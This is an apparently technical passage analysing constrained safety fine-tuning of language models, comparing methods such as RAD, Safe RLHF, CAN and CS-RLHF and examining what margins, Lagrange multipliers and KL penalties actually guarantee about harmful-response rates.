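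Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

The candidate must exceed any given level of harm no more often than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model's responses have harm scores of 0, 2 and 10, each a third of the time. A candidate with scores of 0, 1 and 9 passes. A candidate with scores of 0, 0 and 11 has a lower average than the reference model but fails, because its worst responses are more harmful.

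Dominance is a strict condition, and two models often fail it in both directions. A spectral risk measure is a less demanding alternative that reduces the distribution to one number,

ρ_w = ∫₀¹ w(q) · Q(q) dq,

where the weights w(q) are never negative, never decrease as q rises, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the highest tenth of costs gives the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst 10% of responses. If a model's responses cost 10 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.5 but the CVaR is 5. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of CVaR on the reward side, where training raises the average reward of the worst responses instead of the average over all of them. Dominance implies that every spectral risk measure is at least as low for the candidate as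 for the reference model, so a developer who achieved it would not have to choose the weights.

### What RAD constrains

RAD doesn't impose dominance directly. It adds up the improvements over the reference model at all quantiles and requires the total to reach a number κ:

L(π, ref) = ∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

During training, Chittepu and colleagues sample responses, sort their harm scores and compare the two models quantile by quantile. They smooth this comparison with a technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible, so that it gives a usable gradient for updating the policy.

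They trained the tuned Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and seven weightings, three runs each, using reward and cost models learned from the BeaverTails data. For comparison, they trained it with Safe RLHF and a threshold of −10, which requires about the same improvement in average cost because the reference model's average was near zero. The cost model classified 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. They also tested all the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

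| RAD weighting | Share of safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 | 38% / 40% |
| Value-at-risk (one high quantile) | 0.88 | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | 0.97 | 29% / 25% |
| Linear | 0.94 | 34% / 29% |
| Wang | 0.96 | 25% / 26% |
| Power | 0.96 | 30% / 21% |
| Exponential | 0.96 | 28% / 20% |

All seven RAD models beat the reference model in 67% to 77% of the HarmBench comparisons. Their advantage over Safe RLHF is much less clear. Chittepu and colleagues write that the RAD models give a higher proportion of safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven don't, and the value-at-risk version's proportion had a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions have the most convincing lead. The CVaR version gave the most safe responses, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and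 the reward model scored its responses as less helpful.

These results seem to favour extra weight on the tail rather than dominance itself. The uniform version, which compares quantiles without extra weight on bad outcomes, did about as well as Safe RLHF. The training algorithms also differed. RAD used a simple policy-gradient method and Safe RLHF used PPO, a more elaborate one that trains additional networks, so some of the differences in results may have nothing to do with the constraint.

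The constraint can hold even when the candidate is more harmful on average than the reference model. Suppose every response of the reference model has cost 0, while the candidate's responses have cost −20 with probability 0.9 and +200 with probability 0.1. With uniform weights, the candidate improves by 20 on nine tenths of the quantiles, which contributes 18. It is worse by 200 on the remaining tenth, but the maximum in the formula counts this as zero. The total of 18 exceeds κ = 10, so the constraint holds. Yet the average cost has risen from 0 to 0.9 · (−20) + 0.1 · 200 = +2, and one response in ten is now extremely harmful.

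The paper's Corollary 3 contains the missing piece. It bounds the candidate's risk by

ρ_w(π) ≤ ρ_w(ref) − κ + L(ref, π),

where L(ref, π) is the reverse term, which adds up the quantile gaps where the candidate is worse. In the example it is 0.1 · 200 = 20, so the corollary allows a risk of up to +10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint guarantees an improvement of κ only if the reverse term vanishes, and some improvement only if it is smaller than κ. They add that it typically approaches zero as training converges. That is an observation about training, and nothing in the constraint enforces it. Their main results report the improvement minus the reverse term, so a reader can't see from them how large the reverse term was.

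Weights help in this example only if they almost completely ignore the good outcomes. The CVaR weighting counts only the worst tenth of outcomes, which shows no improvement, so it rejects the candidate. The linear weighting, w(q) = 2q, still gives a total of 16.2 and accepts it, even though the corresponding risk measure has risen by 21.8. A direct limit on the reverse term, or on the difference between the two risks, would reject the candidate under both weightings.

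### Dominance and shifts between prompts

RAD pools the costs from all prompts into one distribution for each model, which brings back the problem with f(x). The table shows two equally common prompts, A and B, with one response from each model. Its lower half adds 10 to every cost on prompt A, which doesn't change how the two models' responses to the same prompt compare.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
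|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, original costs | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Candidate, original costs | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Reference model, shifted costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Candidate, shifted costs | 18 | 0 | 9 |

The candidate's average cost is 1 lower than the reference model's both before and after the shift. Before the shift, the candidate's sorted costs are 0 and 8 and the reference model's are 0 and 10, so dominance holds. After it, the candidate's are 0 and 18 and the reference model's are 10 and 10, so dominance fails. With uniform weights and κ = 2, the shift has the opposite effect on RAD's constraint. The total improvement rises from 1 to 5, so the candidate fails before the shift and passes after it.

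The RAD cost model was trained only on comparisons, so its training data do not determine which half of the table is right. This is again an inference from the formulas, and the practical effect could be small if the cost model happens to place prompts sensibly on a common scale. Safety labels would help by giving costs on different prompts the same zero. But they constrain only the sign of each cost, and a pooled distribution also depends on how far above zero the cost of a harmful response is.

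A second limitation is that pooling compares the candidate's worst responses with the reference model's worst responses, whichever prompts they come from. In the example, dominance therefore holds with the original costs even though the candidate is worse by 8 on prompt A. A user who sends prompt A gets a more harmful answer than before and gains nothing from the improvement on prompt B.

A developer can avoid both problems by subtracting the reference model's average cost on each prompt from the candidate's, and then limiting the average of the worst 10% of these differences. The shift cancels within each prompt, so the differences in the table are +8 and −10 in both halves, and the deterioration on A is visible. This method needs many responses per prompt from each model because differences between single responses are noisy. If a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, comparing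 single responses from it against each other would make it look worse on some prompts even though the model is the same.

### The margin

When harm is measured by the ordinary average, a margin of zero requires the candidate to be at most as harmful as the reference model. In practice, a candidate needs to be somewhat safer than the reference model to have a good chance of passing, and how much safer depends on the number of held-out prompts. If fine-tuning left the model's harmfulness exactly unchanged, the constraint would hold, but a test with δ = 0.05 would still reject the candidate about 95% of the time, because the test can't reliably separate no increase from a tiny one.

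A positive margin allows for this uncertainty, but it means the developer accepts some additional harm. Medical researchers use such a margin in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a stated amount. If the measure only records whether a response is harmful, the margin is in percentage points, and its meaning depends on the starting rate. One extra point is a 2% relative increase for Alpaca-7B, which has a rate of 53%, and a 41% relative increase for the safety-trained version, which has a rate of 2.45%. A margin of 1 on the scale of a learned cost model is harder to interpret, and a developer would need to read responses to decide whether it is tolerable.

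Huang and colleagues tried eight margins on cost, from +1.4 to −5.4. Seven were negative, so they required the candidate to be safer than the reference model. Their method, which computes the weight on safety before training the model, nearly met the margins. When the reference model already gives very few harmful responses, a margin can be so ambitious that no useful policy meets it.

This formulation allows a separate margin for each kind of harm. A developer could tolerate a rise of half a percentage point in rude responses but no increase in help with weapons.

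Margins add up when a developer updates a model repeatedly. If each update may raise the rate of harmful responses by half a percentage point over the previous version, ten updates can take it from 2% to 7% without any update violating its constraint. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic program, judged on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points on each. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse, so every two updates made both 1.25 points worse. A policy of comparing each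 version with the last approved one let both measures deteriorate substantially.

Comparing every version with the original prevents that slide, but once the program has improved, a later version can lose all of the improvement and still be no worse than the original. In a simulation where submitted versions improved for a while and then alternated between decline and recovery, this policy performed about as badly as approving everything.

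Feng and colleagues' better policies required a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so each test can use the full error rate set for that update. In their simulations, this controlled bio-creep and still let most of the beneficial updates through. A language-model developer who keeps the weights of earlier releases could do the same. If the tests made no errors, the newest model would be at most one margin more harmful than the safest earlier release, however many updates lay between them.

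## Training under the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier

With the reference model, the cost model and the margin settled, a developer still has to train a helpful model that meets the constraint. Training can only push a single number up, so the constraint has to become part of that number. The usual choice is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E_π[c(x, y)] − E_ref[c(x, y)] − m).

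The bracket at the end is the amount by which the policy exceeds the permitted cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, works as a price: a policy has to gain λ points of reward to make up for one extra point of cost. For any fixed λ, the best policy is again a tilted version of the reference model, with r − λc in place of r:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β) / Z(x).

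As λ rises, the expected cost of this policy falls. If the policy already meets the constraint at λ = 0, λ can stay at zero. Otherwise, the right λ is the value at which the constraint just holds.

### One prompt with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, β is 1 and the margin is zero. The reference model refuses half the time (reward 0, cost 0), helps safely 40% of the time (reward 1, cost 0) and helps harmfully 10% of the time (reward 2, cost 1). We find π_λ by multiplying each probability by e^(r − λc) and rescaling the products to add up to one. With λ = 0 the products are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739, so the harmful response has probability 0.739 / 2.326, or about 32%.

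| Policy | Refuses | Helps safely | Helps harmfully | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.60 |
| λ = 0 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 1.10 |
| λ = 1.2 | 28% | 60% | 12% | 0.85 |
| λ = 1.43 | 28% | 62% | 10% | 0.82 |
| λ = 2 | 30% | 64% | 6% | 0.76 |

Tuning for reward alone triples the harm. A multiplier λ of about 1.43 holds harm at the reference model's 10%, and the policy is still more helpful than the reference model because it gives safe help in many cases where the reference model refuses. At λ = 1.2, harm rises to about 12%, which violates the constraint.

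The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, so a value that worked with one reward model may fail with another. If the reward model gave the harmful response 3 points instead of 2, a λ of 1.43 would let harm reach 23%, and the developer would need to raise λ to 2.43.

λ also can't be negative. If the developer tolerated up to 40% harm, tuning for reward alone would already comply, at 32%. But a program that searched for the λ at which harm equals 40% would arrive at −0.36 and reward the model for harmful responses. Huang and colleagues point out that one earlier method for language models omits this restriction and so may not solve the constrained problem.

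### Safe RLHF's alternating updates

In practice nobody knows the right λ in advance. Dai and colleagues, who brought this kind of constrained training to RLHF, have the program look for λ while it trains the model. Each step of Safe RLHF goes as follows:

1. The current model responds to a batch of training prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each complete response, and every token incurs a KL penalty for departing from the reference model.
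3. PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better combined score than expected. The combined score is (reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ). PPO gives no extra credit for changing a token's probability by more than 10% in one update, which keeps the steps small.
4. The program compares a moving average of recent costs with the threshold and adjusts λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold).

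When λ is 1 and α is 0.01, an average cost 5 points above the threshold raises λ by about 5%, and one 5 points below lowers it by about 5%. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but the extra factor of λ in the update makes λ slow to grow when it is small. At λ = 0.1, the same violation raises it by only 0.5%, so a model that has complied for a long time can drift over the threshold before λ is large enough to bring the cost back down.

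The division by 1 + λ also affects the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost, so its total weight relative to the reward is (β/2)(1 + λ). Raising λ from 0 to 1 doubles the pull towards the reference model. The program therefore maximises a somewhat different objective from the Lagrangian above, in which β is fixed.

Researchers ran the whole procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model to find prompts on which it still failed. Each round used new preference data and newly trained reward and cost models. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Each round's KL penalty measured distance from the previous round's model, so by the third round nothing in the objective referred to the original Alpaca-7B.

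People found the final model both less harmful and more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Its Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons, respectively.

New prompts and new data must account for part of this improvement. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights on cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, as judge, still preferred Safe RLHF. This is a little surprising, since in theory some fixed weight has the same optimal solution as the adjustable one. Perhaps the best weight lay between the values they tried, or varying the weight during training helps PPO find a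 better model.

### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues compute λ first and then train the model once with that value, a method they call CAN (Constrained Alignment via dualization).

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. This dual function has a closed form, written here with costs instead of their safety scores:

D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_ref[ e^((r − λ·(c − E_ref[c] − m))/β) ] ],

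where the inner average is over the reference model's responses to prompt x. The slope of D at λ is E_ref[c] + m − E_{π_λ}[c], the permitted cost minus the ideal policy's cost. While the ideal policy is too harmful, the slope is negative and λ should go up. D is convex, so it has a single valley, and at the bottom the constraint holds exactly.

In the three-response example, D(λ) = ln(0.5 + 0.4e + 0.1e^(2−λ)) + 0.1λ. It falls from 0.844 at λ = 0 to 0.711 at λ = 1.43, then rises to 0.723 at λ = 2. The policy for λ = 1.43 has an expected reward of 0.817 and a KL penalty of 0.106, and the reward minus the penalty is also 0.711. The lowest value of D thus equals the best value that any policy can achieve under the constraint. The difference between these two values, called the duality gap, is zero here because the policy can assign any probability to any response.

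Because the formula averages only over the reference model's responses, finding λ requires no training. The developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them and searches for the minimum of D. The developer can reuse the scores for a different margin or β. Huang and colleagues then generate artificial preferences from the combined score r − λc and train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to recorded choices without reinforcement learning. Each model took about 15 hours on one graphics processor, compared with their estimate of 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF.

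To test this, they drew 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, computed λ for eight margins and trained a model with each λ. They measured the reduction in average cost on test prompts, using two responses per prompt. The last column of the table compares the intervals for these reductions with the reductions they required.

| λ | Required reduction in average cost | Measured reduction (95% interval) | Requirement |
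|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.4 (an increase of 1.4 allowed) | −1.48 to −0.90 | undecided |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.67 | undecided |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.24 to 1.91 | met |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 2.49 to 3.07 | undecided |
| 0.90 | 3.5 | 3.61 to 4.14 | met |
| 1.13 | 4.2 | 3.89 to 4.38 | undecided |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 4.10 to 4.67 | undecided |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 5.00 to 5.39 | narrowly missed |

The predictions are good. Six of the eight predicted reductions lie within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. The results are much weaker evidence that the constraints hold. A developer who released only models whose whole interval cleared the requirement would release two of the eight. This isn't the fault of the training, since a method that aims exactly at the limit will land on either side of it about equally often. The same cost model supplied the scores for both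 training and measurement, so any harm that the cost model overlooks would not appear in the table.

The calculation of λ can depend on very few samples. With β = 0.1, the value Huang and colleagues used, a one-point advantage in the combined score multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, so one or two of the 128 samples can largely determine the estimate for a prompt. They found that about 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but that with fewer than 100 responses per prompt λ tended to come out too high, especially for demanding margins. This error favors safety but reduces helpfulness.

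The predicted cost also can't fall below the average cost of the safest sampled response to each prompt. The ideal policy might go lower by favoring responses too rare to appear in the sample, so the close match between the prediction and the trained models doesn't show that training reached the ideal policy.

Huang and colleagues also offer a version for developers who have preference data but no reward or cost model. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, and scores each response by how much training changed its probability. This version worked slightly worse, apparently because its scores predicted people's choices less accurately.

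### Why the released model can still violate the constraint

Even if λ is correct in theory, the trained model may be too harmful. The network can't represent every policy, each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the cost, training may oscillate around the solution without converging, and the cost model measures harm imperfectly.

A limited network can create a duality gap. Suppose training can reach only three models. Their values (reward minus KL penalty) are 0.70, 0.58 and 0.50, and their harm rates are 12%, 9% and 2%. The limit is 10%, so the best permitted model is the one with 9% harm. But that model doesn't maximize the Lagrangian at any λ. The model with 12% harm maximizes it below λ = 2, and the model with 2% harm maximizes it above λ = 2. The minimum of the dual function is 0.66, which is 0.08 higher than the value of the best permitted model.

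Alternating updates would switch between the two extremes. If training spent 80% of its steps at the model with 12% harm and the rest at the model with 2%, harm would average 10%, so a theorem about the average over training would hold. But a developer who stopped at a random step would have an 80% chance of releasing a model that violates the constraint.

Noise in the batches adds to this. If the true harm rate is 12%, a batch of 64 responses will have a rate of 10% or less about a third of the time, and λ will then fall when it should rise. Safe RLHF's moving average smooths out some of the noise, but that average includes responses from earlier versions of the model.

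### Training that circles the solution

Training may fail to settle even without noise and with a perfectly flexible policy. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses x to maximise x·y and the other chooses y to minimise it (they use vectors and a matrix). The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, then

x_new = x + α·y,  y_new = y − α·x.

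Each step turns the point (x, y) around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). Starting at a distance of 1 with α = 0.1, the players are 1.64 away after 100 steps, while the average of their 100 positions is about 0.26 away. Proving that the average converges would therefore not show that the last position, known as the last iterate, also converges.

This game has no KL penalty, which in real training pulls the policy back and damps the circling, so Li and colleagues add a small example with one. The model chooses between a harmful response with a reward of 1 and a safe response with a reward of 0. The reference model gives the harmful response 30% of the time, which is also the most the constraint allows, and β is 0.05. The solution is the reference model itself with λ = 1, where the penalty for harm exactly cancels its reward. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary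 updates never settled.

The step size seems decisive here. A calculation near the solution suggests that simultaneous updates settle if the step size for λ is below β divided by the variance of the cost, which is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 0.24. The example therefore illustrates the risk of large steps and weak KL penalties, but it doesn't show that alternating methods generally fail.

The remedy of Li and colleagues is to let each update anticipate the next one. In their language-model experiments, the program adjusts ln λ using

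2g_t − g_{t−1},

where g_t is the current gradient for λ, essentially the current violation, and g_{t−1} is the previous one. If the violation was 5 points and is now 3, the program acts as though it were 1. λ stops climbing sooner and overshoots less.

If the policy can assign any probabilities, the last iterate of the full method provably approaches the solution at a geometric rate. For a neural network, the last iterate is proven only to get within some distance of the best solution the network can represent. That distance depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that a model gives to any response. This probability is extremely small for a response of several hundred tokens, so a developer would have trouble getting a usable number from the theorem.

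An experiment on Alpaca-7B compared the new method with ordinary alternating updates, using learning rates chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. The model's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and the rate for λ was 12 to 50 times as high. At these rates the new method met the safety constraint, while the ordinary one ended up less safe and less helpful. This is good evidence that anticipation makes training less sensitive to badly chosen learning rates. It remains unclear whether the new method improves on a well-tuned Safe RLHF.

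### A bound on the violation

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives an explicit bound on the constraint violation and a method that requires training two models instead of the usual three. The first model learns from the helpfulness comparisons through DPO. The second learns from the harmlessness comparisons, using the first model for information about reward. After each round of training, people label samples of the new model's responses as safe or unsafe, and the program uses these labels to update λ.

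After K rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost exceeds the threshold by at most a constant times

(C_max / (ρ·√K)) · ((λ₁ − 2ρ)² / λ₁ + λ₁) + B/ρ.

C_max bounds the size of any cost, λ₁ is the initial multiplier, and ρ limits how large the multiplier can get. B contains the errors from finite data. Halving the part with √K takes four times as many rounds, and each round requires training the model again.

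The assumptions look mild. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and some policy must satisfy the constraint by some margin, as a model that refuses harmful questions would. The developer must also know a suitable ρ. The difficulty is B, which treats every pair of prompt and response as a separate table entry, so a comparison involving one response provides no information about a similar one. SPIBB's visit counts have the same problem. B grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs and with a factor of roughly e^C_max. Peng and colleagues measured average costs as low as −13.85 with one of the Safe RLHF cost models. If C_max were 13.85, that factor alone would be about a million.

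The bound also applies to a model drawn at random from all K rounds, which few developers would want. The models in the experiments were trained with simpler procedures. Most used a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another started from the λ = 2 model and updated λ for less than an hour, using an existing cost model instead of human labels. The theorem therefore explains why the approach is reasonable, but its failure probability δ doesn't apply to any of the tested models.

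### A fixed penalty and the word "certifiable"

Pandit and colleagues wanted to avoid guarantees that hold only on average over training. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a fixed λ and maximises

E_π[r] − λ · max(E_π[c] − τ, 0),

with the usual KL penalty added in practice. The Lagrangian rewards a policy for going below the threshold τ, whereas this objective is indifferent to any further improvement in safety.

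In the three-response example, the ordinary Lagrangian with λ = 2 reduces harm to 6% and gives up some reward unnecessarily. With the new penalty, every λ of at least 1.43 leads to exactly 10% harm, so the developer doesn't need to choose λ precisely as long as it is large enough. If λ is too small, the penalty doesn't help, and at λ = 1.2 the best policy still has 12% harm.

The theorem behind the method follows from comparing two policies. The best policy under the penalty scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the best policy that satisfies the constraint. A gain in reward must therefore offset the penalty for any violation, so the violation can't be larger than the largest possible gain divided by λ. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, then λ = R_max/ε limits the violation to ε. Pandit and colleagues allow rewards from −R_max to R_max, which doubles the possible gain, so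 this argument requires λ = 2R_max/ε, twice the value in their theorem.

These values are very cautious. In the example, limiting the violation to one percentage point would take λ = 2/0.01 = 200, even though 1.43 removes the violation completely. Such a large weight would also make training erratic, because the harm rate is estimated from each batch and the penalty switches off entirely when the estimate is within the limit. At a true harm rate of 12% and a limit of 10%, that would happen in about a third of batches of 64. The moderate λ that Pandit and colleagues used is therefore sensible.

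Only the ideal solution is "certifiable", but Pandit and colleagues collected data that could form part of a test of the trained model. Their cost model passed 898 of CS-RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts judged 56 of those 898 (about 6%) unsafe. A constraint on the cost model's scores can therefore hold even when some of the responses the cost model passes are harmful.

The same data suggest that CS-RLHF trains good models. People compared its model's responses with those of a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. They found the CS-RLHF response less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, and more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, the CS-RLHF model gave 14 unsafe responses and the Safe RLHF model gave 98, although Pandit and colleagues' own cost model scored these responses.

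### The case for relying on good training

The missing guarantees may matter less if training works. Safe RLHF has no theorem about its final model, but it cut the share of harmful responses by more than 95%. CAN came close to its target at all eight margins. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reports that, on test prompts from the Safe RLHF data, the final Safe RLHF model did better than the models trained with the paper's own method, which has a proof. The scores came from reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. The Safe RLHF model did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

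This is a fair argument for good training methods, but it rests mostly on models that started out very harmful. With a safety-trained reference model and a margin of zero, a small error in λ can determine whether the model meets the constraint, and the training record won't show whether it does.

A test can't replace good training either, because it can only accept or reject the model it receives. If training in the three-response example stops at λ = 1.2, a reliable test will reject the model for its 12% harm, and users will keep a reference model that refuses half the time. Training with λ = 2 instead produces a model with about 6% harm, well below the 10% limit, and keeps three quarters of the reward gain that the constraint allows. HC-RLHF leaves a similar margin by training against a stricter limit than the one it later tests.

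## What a KL penalty toward the reference model guarantees about harm

Nearly all the training methods described so far include a KL penalty that keeps the candidate close to the reference model. If two models give almost the same responses, their harm rates should be almost the same too. A small KL divergence does mathematically limit how much the harm rates can differ, but the limit is only useful when the divergence is very small. Training rarely ends with a divergence that small, so a developer can rarely rely on closeness alone.

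### From divergence to harm

Suppose every cost lies between 0 and 1. The candidate's expected cost can exceed the reference model's only if the candidate moves probability from less harmful responses to more harmful ones. Moving one percentage point of probability raises the expected cost by at most 0.01, so the total rise can't exceed the total probability moved, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the KL divergence, which gives

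E_π[c] − E_ref[c] ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π_ref) / 2).

The inequality also holds for averages over prompts. When the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is √0.01 = 0.1, so harm can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If costs span a range of 20 instead of 1, the limit is 20 times as large. If costs have no upper bound, this argument gives no limit.

When harm is a yes-or-no matter, a sharper limit is available. Sort all responses into harmful and harmless, and let p be the reference model's harm rate and q the candidate's. The data-processing inequality states that grouping outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions, so

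q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The left-hand side is the binary KL divergence. The largest q that satisfies the inequality is the highest harm rate the candidate could have.

| KL divergence | Largest rise by Pinsker | Highest harm rate from 0.1% | Highest harm rate from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 nats | 22 points | 3.7% | 11% |
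| 1 nat | 71 points | 22% | 43% |
| 5 nats | no limit | 80% | 100% |

The binary limit is much tighter than Pinsker's when harm is rare, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 can still grow twelvefold at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At 1 nat, even a rate of one in a billion could reach about 6%.

A candidate reaches these worst cases only if all of its divergence goes toward making harmful responses more likely, which is not the aim of most training. But training for reward can come close by accident. In the earlier example with three responses, harm triples to 32% at a divergence of about 0.26 nats, where the worst case is 37%.

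A small KL divergence can also make a model more harmful, because a few tokens often determine what kind of response follows. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the opening words of responses from Olmo-3-7B, a model without chat training. Starting with "I'm sorry" led to more refusals, even of harmless requests, while "Okay," led to more harmful responses to dangerous requests. A response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences, so if a model changes only its opening, only the opening adds to the total. Raising the share of compliant openings from 2% to 10% adds 0.084 nats. Over a 300-token response, that averages less than 0.0003 nats per token, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

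Averaging over prompts hides changes in a similar way. A candidate could diverge by 2 nats on one prompt in 100 and not at all on the others, for an average of 0.02 nats. If the reference model complied with those prompts 10% of the time, the candidate could comply 95% of the time.

### The divergences that training produces

A KL penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model, but it doesn't fix the total divergence. The reference model has no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty must gain at least β in reward per nat on average. Its divergence is therefore at most its gain in reward divided by β. With β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, that allows up to 20 nats. A policy with that much divergence could respond harmfully every time, even if the reference model did so only twice in a billion responses.

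The actual divergence is known only after training, and it varies widely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trained two small chat models on three tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. All six runs used β = 0.05, but their final divergences were 0.4, 1.5, 2.6, 4.1, 34.9 and 70.6. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced final divergences between 9.2 and about 1,255.

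The researchers computed the KL divergence by averaging over the reference model's responses instead of the candidate's, which swaps p and q in the binary formula. If the values are in nats, the smallest would allow a harm rate of 2% to rise to about 39%, and the next smallest would allow it to rise to 80%. The bounds put almost no limit on the harm rate in the other runs.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed two models mostly in the first two tokens. It raised the probability of one opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo-3-7B, and of another from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. By the data-processing inequality, the total KL divergence from the starting model was at least 0.68 nats for Olmo and 1.2 nats for Qwen. With divergences of 0.68 and 1.2 nats, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 could rise to 16% and 26%, respectively.

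Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when a program can check the model's answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples, though the Kimi developers kept the penalty for stability.

A developer could instead enforce a limit by rejecting any candidate whose divergence exceeds it. To guarantee that a harm rate of 2% rises to no more than 2.5%, the limit would have to be about 0.0006 nats, several hundred times smaller than the smallest divergence in *Retaining by Doing*. A limit that strict would leave the model little room to learn. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that developers usually tune the divergence limit by trial and error, although what they care about is the level of risk.

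Checking the limit also takes work, because the divergence over whole responses has to be estimated from samples. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that the logarithm of a response's importance weight is a sum over tokens, and that its variance grows with the response's length. Estimates for long chains of reasoning are therefore noisy. A developer with both models' weights can reduce the noise by computing the divergence exactly at each token, but still has to average over sampled texts.

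The estimate also applies only to the prompts used to compute it. Two models could respond identically to every mathematics problem and completely differently to requests for weapons, so a small divergence on the training task does not bound harm on other prompts.

There is some evidence that models forget less when they stay closer to the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its old skills. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning also kept models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did, even without a KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* reports a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 and some runs that diverged less but forgot more. Both studies mainly measured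 skills such as answering exam questions and following instructions, so their findings may not apply to refusing dangerous requests.

### Closeness has no direction

Suppose the reference model's harm rate is 2%. A KL divergence of 0.008 nats is enough to double that rate to 4%, and about the same divergence is enough to cut it to 0.5%. A limit of 0.01 nats therefore allows either change.

A stricter KL limit lowers the maximum rise in harm, but it can't guarantee that harm won't rise. For small changes, the maximum rise under a limit of ε nats is about √(2p(1 − p)ε), where p is the reference model's rate of harmful responses. If p is 2% and the limit is 0.0001 nats, harm can still rise by about 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of its original rate. Because of the square root, making the limit 100 times stricter makes the maximum rise only 10 times smaller. Any limit above zero allows some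 policy that is more harmful than the reference model, as long as the reference model gives both harmful and harmless responses.

The direction comes from the reward. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analysed how the ideal policy under a KL penalty changes a model's safety. In terms of cost, their result for each prompt is

E_π[c] − E_ref[c] = Cov_ref(c, e^(r/β)) / E_ref[e^(r/β)],

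where Cov_ref is the covariance over the reference model's responses. If harmful responses tend to earn more reward, harm rises. If they tend to earn less, harm falls. If cost and reward are independent, harm stays exactly the same, however far the policy moves.

Cho and colleagues argue that independence is plausible when the reward comes from a program that checks mathematics or code, because that reward has nothing to do with safety. They compared models before and after such training on five sets of dangerous requests. The harm rate fell by about 3 percentage points on average, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25 points.

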